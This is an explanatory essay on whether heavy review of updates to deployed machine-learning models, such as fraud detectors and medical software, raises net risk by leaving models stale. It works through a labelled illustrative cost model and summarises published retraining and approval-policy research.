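# How the burden of reviewing updates can leave deployed AI models out of date

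## Stale models, update reviews and the question of net risk

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or other software rely on in daily work, for instance to score loan applications, flag tumours on scans or answer customers' questions. Its owners usually update it, which can mean retraining it on newer data, replacing it, rewriting the instructions that steer it or adding new safety filters. Updates can do damage, so many organisations review them first. The review burden is the staff time, money, delay and uncertainty that approval adds to an update. Under a heavy burden a team may update less often, and the model in use may get worse as conditions around it change. Whether heavier review raises or lowers total risk is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bank and a hospital.

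### A fraud model and its committee

Suppose an invented payment company uses a model to score every card purchase for fraud. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment firm's Radar system, this real fraud detector evaluates more than 1,000 payment characteristics in under 100 milliseconds. About 1 online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks about 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, about 1,000 would therefore be fraudulent and about 1,000 legitimate ones would be blocked, so both missed fraud and wrongful blocks matter.

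At the hypothetical company, every retraining needs approval from a change advisory board, software firms' term for a committee outside the team that approves changes to live systems. The board meets every four weeks.

Suppose a gang starts testing stolen card numbers on day 0, making small purchases that the model scores as harmless. The team doesn't notice, because it learns of the fraud only after cardholders spot the charges and dispute them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts this delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. Here the alarm sounds on day 35. The team writes a proposal, gathers recent payments with known outcomes and trains a candidate overnight (Stripe cut its training time to under two hours). After a week of tests on payments kept out of the training data, the candidate is ready on day 45. The team spends another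 week on the documents and just misses the committee's meeting on day 52. The committee approves the update on day 80. The team then begins a staged rollout, releasing the update to a small share of users first and to more if measurements stay good. The new model scores every payment from day 96.

The old model stayed in use for all 96 days. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) includes this in its simulation of retraining, where the old model keeps making predictions until its replacement is live. The committee caused only part of the delay. Late labels took 35 days, building and testing 10, committee paperwork and queueing 35, and the rollout 16. Without the committee, the company would still have run the old model for 61 days.

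The numbers are made up, but banks do consider procedures like this. *ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits, proposes an alert when a 30-day average of detection quality falls more than 5% below its baseline. Stakeholders would then have to approve retraining on 12 months of labelled data before the pipeline trained and tested a candidate model. US bank regulators do not ask for a committee vote on each retraining. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is not binding on banks. Under it, validation generally comes before a model's first use, and the timing of later checks can vary with the model and how often changes are made. Practice can be stricter than the written guidance. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), a trade group, complained that examiners had often treated the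 earlier version as binding on anti-money-laundering tools. In 2025 the same group told the White House science office that model-risk rules had delayed new or updated AI tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). The group was lobbying for lighter rules, and regulators have since replaced the guidance it objected to.

At the other extreme, Stripe trained and evaluated new fraud models daily, according to an older press release, Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. At that pace, a committee that met every four weeks would have 28 candidates to review at each meeting.

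### Updates, and models that nobody updates

The simplest update is retraining on new data of the same kind. Other updates leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists recalibration, altered data pipelines, new thresholds and redesigned interfaces among the changes that can alter outputs or how users should read them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a personnel department that lowers the shortlist cut-off in its hiring software through the vendor's settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. At the payment company, lowering the score at which the system blocks a purchase could affect more customers than retraining would.

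Some updates come from the vendor. In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor replaces a tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and accuracy shifts significantly. A customer who was not told would see only that the tool behaves differently. People say "the model got worse" about such a tool, but they also say it about a model that nobody has changed, where the cause is different. With fixed weights, the fraud model gives the same payment the same score this year and next, but the mix of payments changes, and so does what they indicate about fraud.

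The company can tell the cases apart by saving a few thousand old payments and rescoring them every month. If the scores differ, somebody has changed the system. If the scores match but results on new payments get worse, the model has gone stale. The remedies conflict, because silent changes call for more notice and testing of updates, while staleness calls for more updates. Ferrario and Hatherley reject silent change. They also reject a complete halt to updates, because a halted system becomes less suited to its surroundings as they change.

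Staleness is the loss of performance or safety from keeping a model after conditions have changed or a better version exists. For example, Stripe reported that in early testing its upgraded models cut fraud by over 25% compared with their predecessors, without increasing false alarms. Anyone still using the old models would have missed this improvement even if criminals had not changed their methods.

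Drift usually means a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several changes that can look alike on a chart of rising errors.

| Change | What moves | In the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Small purchases from new accounts used to be harmless; now most come from gangs testing cards |
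| Covariate drift | P(X), with P(Y given X) fixed | A travel agency joins, and typical payments get larger |
| Label shift | P(Y) | Fraud rises from 1 payment in 1,000 to 3 |
| Data corruption | The recorded X, through a fault | A broken feed stamps every purchase as made at midnight |

Concept drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Data corruption differs from all three because there is no real change for the model to learn, and a model retrained on the broken feed learns the fault instead.

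Fraud can change much faster than a monthly committee can respond. *SR-Fraud* (2026) draws on nine weeks of production payment data, with 235 frauds in the eighth week and between 38 and 103 in each of the others. A burst like that could start and finish between two meetings. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a production system's score fell from 61.27% in April to 19.27% in May, with the share of fraud caught held at 80%. That drop seems too sudden to be slow ageing, and a model retrained in late April might have suffered it too.

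Drift also doesn't always reduce a model's performance. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested a fixed anomaly detector on a public set of card transactions whose inputs had shifted with no detectable concept drift. Its F1, a measure that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Part of that fall may reflect fraud becoming rarer, which tends to lower F1. Retrained detectors scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but also declined. Dasari used a different kind of model on the same dataset and found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted, but saw little or no consistent loss of performance.

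Opponents who adapt on purpose are a harder case. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the throwaway web addresses that malware generates. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses from later years, and those trained on 2023 data degraded rapidly within a year or two.

### Freezing, batching and bypass

Back at the payment company, the team lead estimates that a retraining gains a point or two of accuracy, takes five weeks of paperwork and waiting, and may be sent back with questions. Skipping one quarter seems reasonable, and so does skipping the next. The company has now frozen its model, meaning it has stopped updating it, although no one decided to. Rules can also require a freeze, as with medical devices whose makers must keep the algorithms locked. The law can also encourage a freeze without requiring one. Under *Article 111* of the EU's AI Act, most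 high-risk systems already in use when the relevant rules begin to apply become subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, advises companies to "control changes carefully" after the cut-off date. This shows an incentive to freeze, but not that anyone has frozen a model because of it.

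Another response is batching, which means saving up changes and releasing them together. If one approval takes about as much work as another, a team has reason to put the retraining, four new input signals and a revised threshold into a single quarterly submission. Every change then waits for the slowest. If losses rise after release, the team has six possible causes to investigate, and going back to the old version removes the good changes along with the bad. The software-delivery research programme DORA describes the same pattern in ordinary software, where heavy outside approval tends to produce larger and less frequent releases. DORA connects these with a higher change fail rate, the share of releases that harm service and need repair. With a model, the company may also wait weeks for the labels that would reveal the harm.

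Bypass means making a change through a path with lighter review or none. On day 36 an analyst could write a rule that blocks purchases under two dollars from accounts less than a day old. The rule takes an afternoon to write, and the committee never sees it because the committee reviews only models. The Federal Reserve draws a similar line, excluding deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model where no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. Chartis Research's *Model Risk in Anti-Money Laundering Programs* points out that anti-money-laundering tools classed as models face higher compliance standards than simple queries and reports. That gives a team a reason to avoid classing its tool as a model. The distinction is also unclear enough that the American Bankers Association (2021) asked regulators for examples to distinguish rules from models.

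A bypass can help, since the analyst's rule might stop the gang 60 days before the retrained model takes over. Emergency routes exist for this reason, and the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Problems are more likely to come later, as rules accumulate that nobody has tested together. Members of the Bank Policy Institute reported that they found it hard to switch off old anti-money-laundering rules, even ones that had led to very few reports of suspicious activity, because they feared missing something.

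### Two ways to be wrong

The committee can approve a bad update, or it can leave a bad model in place.

Review committees exist to catch bad updates, but some are hard to spot. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model that, after retraining, begins to rely on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. The share of payments declined stays at 12.5%, and fraud loss per transaction moves from 0.023 to 0.024, well within the noise. A reviewer would find the problem only by checking which customers the model now declines. A more familiar problem is a regression, where something that worked before an update fails after it. Stripe's engineers found that simply removing one component of Radar would cut recall, the share of fraud caught, by 1.5%, so they redesigned the model first. An update can also cause problems in someone else's system.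 Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's risk score becomes more accurate for elderly patients, and another vendor's ward alarm performs worse because it was tuned to the old scores.

Keeping a bad model causes a different pattern of harm. The model misses some extra frauds each day, spread over many cardholders, and nobody can trace them to a release date or a signed decision. Ordinary review tends to miss this harm because committees consider proposals, and a team doesn't have to submit one to run last year's model for another quarter. EU law has a similar asymmetry. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The passage of time alone does not meet this definition.

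Reviewers do take ageing into account. The Federal Reserve treats monitoring for deterioration as part of sound practice, and the EU obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. A committee that compares a candidate with the current model on recent payments also considers both errors at once. But that comparison happens only when a candidate arrives, and at the payment company a monitoring finding leads to a new proposal and another wait. Keeping the current model needs no one's approval. Sadeghian and colleagues avoid this asymmetry in their simulations by penalising every wrong prediction as well as every retraining, alert and return to an older version, so the errors made by leaving a model unchanged also count.

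### What would have to be true

Net risk is the expected harm from bad updates plus the expected harm from staleness. Heavier review should reduce the harm from bad updates. The argument that it can still raise net risk has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

Review burden leaves models out of date only if it leads teams to delay or skip updates. The best evidence would compare similar models under heavier and lighter review, or the same team before and after a change of rules. Complaints about committees are weaker evidence, since a team may also hold back updates because labels are late, computing is expensive or the expected gain is small. The Bank Policy Institute reported "substantial delays" in updating anti-money-laundering tools at members that generally validate all such tools before use. That report bears directly on whether review delays updates, but the institute is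 an interested party and the tools differ from fraud models.

The changed behaviour must then make models stale, and a model's age alone does not show that it is stale. A team that had frozen Dasari's classifier on the public card data would have lost little. Bypassing review may even keep a system current for a while, as the analyst's rule does.

Finally, the added harm has to exceed the harm that review prevents. Otherwise the committee is worth having even if it slows updates and lets models go stale. Prevented harm is by far the hardest part to measure because it leaves little evidence. A rejected candidate never runs, and a team that expects scrutiny may repair faults before it submits anything. Failure counts can mislead because a committee that halves the number of updates may halve the failures per year without making any single update safer. Averages can also hide the most important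 cases. A company can refund many missed frauds, but restoring the old version may not undo the harm from a single discriminatory or dangerous update.

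## What a simple cost model predicts

A small calculation can show roughly how damaging bad updates must be before heavy review reduces net risk. A formula from inventory theory nearly fits the problem. A shop pays a fixed cost for every delivery and a holding cost for the goods it stores, so ordering less often saves money on deliveries but adds to storage costs. In 1913 Ford W. Harris worked out the order size that minimizes the total cost, now known as the economic order quantity. A team with a deployed model faces a similar choice, because every update requires a review and carries some risk, but the model gets older each week it isn't updated.

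The model below adapts that formula. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

### How often a team should update

Suppose a team releases an update every T weeks. A model's age is the time since its training data ended, and each week of age adds d to the harm the model does per week. Review delays every release by D weeks, so a new model is D weeks old when it goes live and D + T weeks old when its successor replaces it. Its average age in use is D + T/2, so staleness adds an average of d(D + T/2) to the harm per week.

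Each update is bad with probability p. Review catches a share q of the bad ones, and one that gets through does harm L, so the expected harm per release is p(1 − q)L. Each review also costs the team K in staff time. The team's total cost per week is

[K + p(1 − q)L]/T + d(D + T/2)

A longer interval shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −[K + p(1 − q)L]/T² + d/2 = 0. Solving for T gives the team's best interval:

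T = √(2[K + p(1 − q)L]/d)

The delay D gives the team no reason to change its release schedule, because it makes every model older by the same amount however often the team releases. A higher review cost K does lengthen the interval between releases, but less than proportionally, because K is under a square root. If paperwork is nearly the whole cost of a release, quadrupling it roughly doubles the interval.

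Net risk counts harm and leaves out staff time, so K disappears from it:

p(1 − q)L/T + d(D + T/2)

K still affects net risk, because the team considers K when it chooses T.

### Light and heavy review compared

Let one unit of harm or cost be $1,000, and compare two ways of reviewing the same model.

| | Meaning | Light review | Heavy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of one review to the team | 2 | 40 |
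| q | Share of bad updates caught | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | Weeks of delay | 0 | 3 |
| p | Chance that an update is bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | Extra weekly harm per week of age | 1 | 1 |

If a bad update does harm of 100, the team under light review updates every 3.7 weeks and net risk is about 3.2 per week. Under heavy review, the team updates every 9.1 weeks and net risk is about 7.6 per week. Heavy review reduces the harm from bad updates by 1.2 per week, but the three-week delay adds 3.0 and the longer interval between updates adds 2.7.

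If a bad update does harm of 1,000, net risk is lower under heavy review (about 9.0) than under light review (about 10.0). The two are equal when the harm, L, is about 745. Delays that both teams share don't affect the comparison. At the payment company, for example, late labels, testing and rollout took 61 days even without the committee, which would add 8.7 to both figures.

At the higher stakes, both teams update about every ten weeks. One waits because it fears releasing something bad, and the other waits because its reviews are burdensome. Someone who compared only their release dates would conclude that heavy review had no effect on behaviour.

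Heavy review's advantage at L = 1,000 is fragile and holds only when harm alone is counted. With staff time included, the weekly totals are 10.2 under light review and 13.0 under heavy review, and heavy review breaks even only when L reaches about 1,900. The formula also assumes that the team repairs a caught update immediately and for free. If the team instead has to wait for its next scheduled release, with the same intervals, net risk becomes 10.5 under light review and 10.0 under heavy review. If the heavy reviewers also wrongly rejected about one good update in twenty, heavy review would lose its remaining advantage.

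So far the team has given full weight to the harm from staleness. In practice it may give less, since users bear much of that harm. If the team counts only a quarter of it, both intervals double. At L = 100, net risk rises to 4.4 under light review and 12.1 under heavy review. At L = 1,000, it is 12.6 and 13.5, so heavy review no longer has the lower risk.

The organisation could also encourage more frequent updates, for instance by paying for reviews centrally so that the team ignores K. The interval that minimises net risk is √(2p(1 − q)L/d). Under heavy review with L = 1,000, this is 4.5 weeks instead of ten, and net risk falls from 9.0 to 7.5. With L = 100, it is 1.4 weeks, and net risk falls from 7.6 to 4.4, which is still worse than under light review. A 1.4-week interval with a three-week delay also requires reviewers to handle several updates at once. Dasari's simulator, by contrast,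 does not allow a second retraining to start while one is in progress.

### Larger batches

Assuming a constant p is reasonable for a team that only retrains on newer data with the same recipe. Most teams also have other changes waiting, and the longer they wait between releases, the more of these changes each release includes.

Suppose first that every change has its own small chance of being bad, so that p grows in proportion to T. If p is 10% for a batch collected over four weeks, then p = 0.025T. Dividing the expected harm by T cancels the T, so bad updates do the same expected harm per week on any schedule. Waiting longer only puts the same faults into fewer releases. The risk of a bad update is therefore no longer a reason to wait, and the best interval becomes √(2K/d).

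Changes can also conflict with each other. Three changes form three pairs and six changes form fifteen, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the batch size. If p grows with the square of the interval T and is again 10% at four weeks, then p = T²/160 and the best interval is √(2K/[d + (1 − q)L/80]), so a larger L now shortens the interval.

| How p depends on the interval | L | Light review: weeks between updates, net risk | Heavy review: weeks between updates, net risk |
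|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 10% | 100 | 3.7, 3.2 | 9.1, 7.6 |
| Constant, 10% | 1,000 | 10.2, 10.0 | 10.0, 9.0 |
| Proportional to T | 100 | 2.0, 2.3 | 8.9, 7.7 |
| Proportional to T | 1,000 | 2.0, 13.5 | 8.9, 10.0 |
| Proportional to T² | 100 | 1.6, 1.3 | 8.4, 7.7 |
| Proportional to T² | 1,000 | 0.7, 2.7 | 6.0, 9.7 |

In the proportional case, heavy review does slightly better than before at high stakes, since the team under light review can no longer avoid faults by updating less. In the squared case, heavy review does worse than light review at every value of L. Light review lets a team release small batches, which rarely go wrong. Heavy review lets through only a fifth as many of the bad updates in a batch of a given size, but each review costs twenty times as much, which pushes the team towards large batches that often go wrong.

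The argument for small, frequent releases depends on small releases being almost harmless. Some failures can hit a release of any size, such as a faulty deployment or a broken data feed on the day of training. Adding a fixed 1% chance of failure to every release raises net risk under light review at L = 1,000 from 2.7 to 8.6, against 10.0 under heavy review. If the fixed chance is 2%, heavy review again has the lower net risk, at 10.2 against 12.1 for light review. The choice between the two can therefore depend on a difference of one percentage point in the fixed chance of failure, which few organisations could estimate from their own records.

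The calculation also holds q constant. Reviewers may well miss more when a submission has six changes than when it has one, which would be another reason not to batch changes.

### When harm doesn't grow in a straight line

Harm from ageing usually has a ceiling. A fraud model, for example, can miss at most all of the fraud. Suppose weekly harm at age a is H(1 − e^(−a/τ)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off at H. With H = 5 and τ = 5 weeks, weekly harm initially grows by 1 per week, as before.

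An update now avoids harm only until the new model is as stale as the old one. The total harm avoided is at most Hτe^(−D/τ), even if the team never updates again. This limit is 25 with no delay and 13.7 with a three-week delay. If K + p(1 − q)L is larger than the limit, the team does best to freeze the model. With L = 100, K + p(1 − q)L is 7 under light review, so the team keeps updating about every five weeks and net risk is 2.9. Under heavy review it is 41, so the team freezes the model and net risk is 5.0. With L = 1,000, both teams freeze their models, and review quality makes no difference because neither team submits updates.

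Neither effect appears when harm grows in a straight line without limit. Some update then always becomes worthwhile eventually, so even a very burdensome review only slows the team down, and delay doesn't influence the team's choice. When harm has a ceiling, delay reduces the value of each update and can lead a team to stop updating altogether.

Suppose instead that conditions change suddenly, at random, about once every twenty weeks, and that each change adds 20 to weekly harm until a model trained on newer data takes over. Average harm still grows by 1 per week of age, so the earlier numbers still apply to a team that updates on a fixed schedule. But a team that notices each change at once can leave the model alone until a change happens, then start an update immediately. Net risk is then (20D + p(1 − q)L)/20, if no second change arrives before the update is deployed. With L = 100, it is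 0.25 under light review and 3.05 under heavy review. With L = 1,000, it is 2.5 and 3.5, and heavy review now gives the lower net risk only if L is above 1,500. The cost of a review no longer affects net risk, as long as the team still thinks the update worthwhile, but each week of delay adds 1. If the team learns of each change five weeks late, as the payment company did, net risk rises by 5 under either kind of review.

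Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, analyse sudden changes more thoroughly. In their model, a provider trains centrally and sends copies to customers' devices. Loss jumps when conditions change and falls as the provider trains. If training stops, loss stays level until the next change, so age alone does no harm. The provider minimises average loss within a spending limit, and the best plan depends on how long conditions tend to last. If a long stable period means that the next change is probably closer, the provider should train as hard as possible straight after each change and then stop. The paper proves that this plan is best only in such cases, and that the obvious rules of thumb are not the best if conditions that have lasted a long time can be expected to last even longer. Where early training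 is best, an approval queue would fall in the weeks just after a change, when the provider is in the greatest hurry.

Conditions can also recur, in which case the harm from using an old model may fall as it ages. A fraud model trained last December might suit this December's shopping better than one trained in July.

### Published models of retraining cost

Researchers have published several formulas for deciding when to retrain. Most compare the cost of an update with the errors of an old model, as the formula above does, but few include the time between deciding to update and releasing the updated model.

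Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat an update as an investment. Their measure is

return = Σ [loss of old model − loss of new model] / (computing + missed predictions + labelling + communication)

The sum runs over the predictions made until the next update, and a team should update only if it expects the gain to exceed the cost. In one of the paper's examples, a model of a chemical plant could update itself every second, or 30 million times a year, although the plant changes enough to need an update only about once a year. The paper measures the gain by keeping the old model running in the background after its replacement, so a bad update shows up as a negative gain only after release. The cost includes "missed predictions", which are only those the system can't make while it is busy updating. A backup copy of the model solves that, and the paper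 goes on to treat the cost as roughly zero. The cost model has no term for approval delay.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, divide time into batches of data and add up one cost per batch:

total cost = Σ (κ if the team retrains, staleness cost if it keeps the old model)

κ is the number of extra wrong predictions the owner would accept to avoid retraining. Five seconds of training might have a κ of 150, for example. A company could assign a κ to a committee meeting in the same way. The staleness cost is how much higher the old model's loss is on the newest data than on the data it learned from, with more weight on cases like those that users ask about. If studio apartment prices change but customers ask only about mansions, the model has barely gone stale. This is more realistic than assuming that harm depends only on the model's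 age.

This formula, too, leaves out approval delay, since a retrained model starts with no staleness in the same batch where the team decides to retrain. It also barely registers one kind of bad update. A model that was poor from the start, and equally poor on its own training data, has no staleness cost because its loss hasn't increased. As in the square-root formula, the best fixed interval lengthens as retraining gets more expensive, but it can lengthen in jumps. On a synthetic dataset whose correct labels reversed every ten batches, the best interval jumped from two batches to ten when κ passed 50.

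Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use the model's actual loss instead of its increase:

total cost = eN(α × number of retrainings + Σ average loss in each period)

Here N is the number of predictions per period, e is the price of an error, and α is the price of one retraining divided by eN. A retraining that makes the model worse counts against the team through higher loss. The authors also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If training on one more period of data never changes average loss by more than g, the best schedule over H periods has at most H − √(α/g) retrainings. With ten periods, g = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the limit is six. With α = 0.9, it falls below one, so the team should never retrain. The pattern was similar on their electricity-price data, where the best schedule in hindsight averaged 5.6 retrainings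 at the lower retraining price and none at the higher.

Regol and colleagues give "high-stakes settings requiring extensive validation" as a case where α is large. Heavier review therefore raises the cost of retraining but takes no time, and the new model serves in the same period. Ignoring the delay could leave out most of the damage. In the worked example with L = 100, delay alone accounted for 3.0 of the 4.4 by which heavy review was worse. In principle, delay is easy to add by making the model in use in period t the last one that the team trained at least D periods earlier.

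*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) adds a penalty for instability. It scores each approach by average loss + α × computing time + γ × instability, again leaving out delay. When α and γ were close to zero, updating when a monitor triggered it worked best. Fixed schedules were best at moderate values of α, and at high values it was best to keep the form of the model and update only its parameters. Organisations that disagree about the right schedule may simply be giving different weights to computing time and instability.

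Two of the newest models include delay. Dasari limits the number of retrainings to 5, 10 or 20 instead of assigning each one a cost, and judges each retraining rule by accuracy after conditions change. Training and deployment together take between 3 and 2,050 steps, in synthetic data streams of 10,000 steps. A fixed wait for approval would have the same effect as a longer deployment time, but the simulation doesn't include the possibility that a reviewer rejects an update.

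Sadeghian and colleagues come closest to modelling review. They maximise

correct predictions − (retrainings × price) − (alerts × price) − (rollbacks × price)

where a rollback is a return to the older model. Delay has no price of its own, but the old model's errors during the wait reduce the number of correct predictions. Every retrained model must pass two tests on live cases, first on a fifth of them and then on all of them, and each test has to wait for labels. With the default settings, a full update takes about 6,390 predictions from the change in conditions to final acceptance, and the two tests account for 3,700 of those. If conditions change again sooner than that, the system can't finish adapting to one change before the next arrives, and the authors predicted that it would then perform worse.

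## Simulations of approval and retraining rules

The cost model treats a bad update as a single event, but an AI model can also decline through a series of updates that each look acceptable. Suppose a tumour detector finds 90% of tumours. Reviewers approve an update if its detection rate is at most one percentage point lower than that of the version it replaces and it improves on something else, such as false alarms. After ten approvals the detector may find only 80% of tumours, even though the reviewers followed their rule every time. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a similar decline can occur if each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

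Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version limits the total loss of accuracy. If every update must stay within one point of the original 90%, the detector can never fall below 89%, however many updates are approved. But if the detector has since improved to 95%, the same rule would let it fall back to 89%. Comparing each update with every version approved so far would keep it at 94% or above. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes two comparisons used for one update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device, and the makers also checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

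### Approval as a series of tests

These limits hold exactly only if reviewers can measure accuracy exactly, but in practice they have only a sample of cases. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) therefore treated approval as a series of statistical tests in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised only locked algorithms, which do not change with use, and reviewed later updates separately. It had just proposed letting manufacturers make some changes under a plan agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues studied rules for approving updates automatically under such a plan.

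In the simulations, the maker proposes a new model at each time step, which could be a month. A candidate is acceptable if it is better than the existing model on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. Here the margin was five points and the measures were sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. The rule approves a candidate only if its results on newly collected cases would be surprising for an unacceptable model. At the usual 5% level, an unacceptable candidate passes at most one time in twenty, but if twenty of them are tested independently, the chance that at least one is approved could be as high as 64%.

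Feng and colleagues compared six rules. The Fixed rule keeps the first model permanently, and Blind approves every candidate. Baseline tests each candidate against the first model at the 5% significance level. Reset tests it against the current model, like the reviewers of the tumour detector.

The remaining two rules limit errors over time. aACP-BAC (the last three letters stand for "bad approval count") keeps the expected number of bad approvals within any window of 15 steps to 0.2 or less. An approval counts as bad if the new model is an unacceptable replacement for any previously approved model, so the count includes bio-creep. Each test uses part of the 0.2, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the 0.2 is split evenly over 15 candidates, each unacceptable one has about a 1.3% chance of approval. The rule compares each candidate with every approved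 model, oldest first, and the candidate must pass every comparison. An unacceptable candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so each comparison can use the full 1.3%.

aACP-BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") lets a maker earn a larger budget. When an approved model also proves strictly better than the last benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark. The rule limits expected bad approvals to 0.2 times one plus the expected number of new benchmarks in the window, so two new benchmarks would raise the allowance to 0.6. It counts benchmarks because a maker could inflate a count of approvals by switching back and forth between two models, each an acceptable replacement for the other.

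Neither rule gives a permanent guarantee. With monthly steps, aACP-BAC's limit still permits an average of two bad approvals in twelve and a half years. If the window were infinitely long, the budget would never return and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

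### What the rules approved

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with simulated patients whose characteristics did not change over time. They varied what the maker proposed:

- **Slow decline:** over 200 steps, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns.
- **Ups and downs:** proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately worsened and improved in stretches of ten, over 100 steps in all.
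- **More data:** over 40 steps, the maker retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients.
- **Big improvements:** over 20 steps, each proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures.

The table gives sensitivity in per cent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Rule | Slow decline: final | Ups and downs: final | More data: average over time | Big improvements: average over time |
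|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Blind | Uninformative model | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Under slow decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about seven points on both measures, while Baseline approved about one and lost very little. With ups and downs, Baseline failed instead. The proposals soon became much better than the first model, so nearly anything could pass, and Baseline approved about 42 updates. Its worst window averaged 6.3 bad approvals, compared with 0.02 for Reset and none for the two stricter rules.

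The strict rules were slower to approve good updates. When the maker retrained on more data, every rule except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of 95% to 96%, but average sensitivity along the way was almost ten points lower under the strict rules than under Blind. Feng and colleagues conclude that the strict rules control bio-creep without substantially reducing the ability to approve good updates. This conclusion fits the final models better than the averages, because the older model was used on patients seen in the meantime. Freezing the model did far more damage, with average sensitivity under Fixed 25 points lower than under the strict rules.

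In these simulations, only the wait for evidence delays an update. A test uses no resources, produces a result immediately, and never discourages the maker from proposing another model. A committee applying the same standards would add further delay.

### Scarce test cases

Feng and colleagues tested candidates only on newly collected cases. But labelled cases are often expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that developers can learn the peculiarities of the test set through reuse, so that later updates score well on it without being better for new patients.

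Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of optimism leads to a poor decision. The study covered 76 real datasets or clinical tasks, along with synthetic ones, and nearly 10,000 update decisions. Under a rule that accepted any gain on the validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better, or were worse, on data held out from the start. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that gained half a point or less on the validation data, and at most 4% among those that gained more than two points.

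The BRIDGE procedure chooses an update on one part of the data and tests it on another. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but such a rule also rejects real improvements too small to prove. The cost model assumed that 10% of updates were bad. Sunaryono's figures for bad updates are higher, but they include ties and tiny losses, so the typical harm may be much smaller than a serious failure.

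A team that can simulate realistic cases with known answers can generate fresh tests for every update. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, did this for two AI agents. One decided whether a drug product was equivalent to a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update to each agent in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times. They wanted the agents to accept at most 5% of the drugs that weren't equivalent, or of the features that didn't work.

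With no checks, these error rates reached 9.8% for drugs and 18.3% for app features. Under continual validation, the researchers' method, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. The final agents were 82% and 96% as able to detect real effects as they would have been with an ideal selection of updates. Continual validation holds every update to a fixed error limit and compares it with the same reference analysis, so small differences between versions can't add up. It also allows a smaller chance of error for each successive update, in proportion to 1/r² for update number r. These chances add up to a finite total however many updates follow, which gives the permanent guarantee that Feng and colleagues' rules lack. The number of simulated cases needed grows only slowly with the number of updates.

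Sun and colleagues also tested a rule that approved an update if it demonstrably improved the agent's ability to detect real effects. In the app example, this rule did worse than no review. The error rate exceeded 5% at some point in 95% of runs, compared with 60% without review, and reached 81.7%. The rule favored updates that made the agent return positive results more often, because this alone can increase the number of real effects it detects.

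Continual validation guarantees error rates only for the kinds of cases the team has simulated. Statisticians know a good deal about what drug-trial data look like, but nobody can simulate next year's fraud as confidently.

### When conditions change

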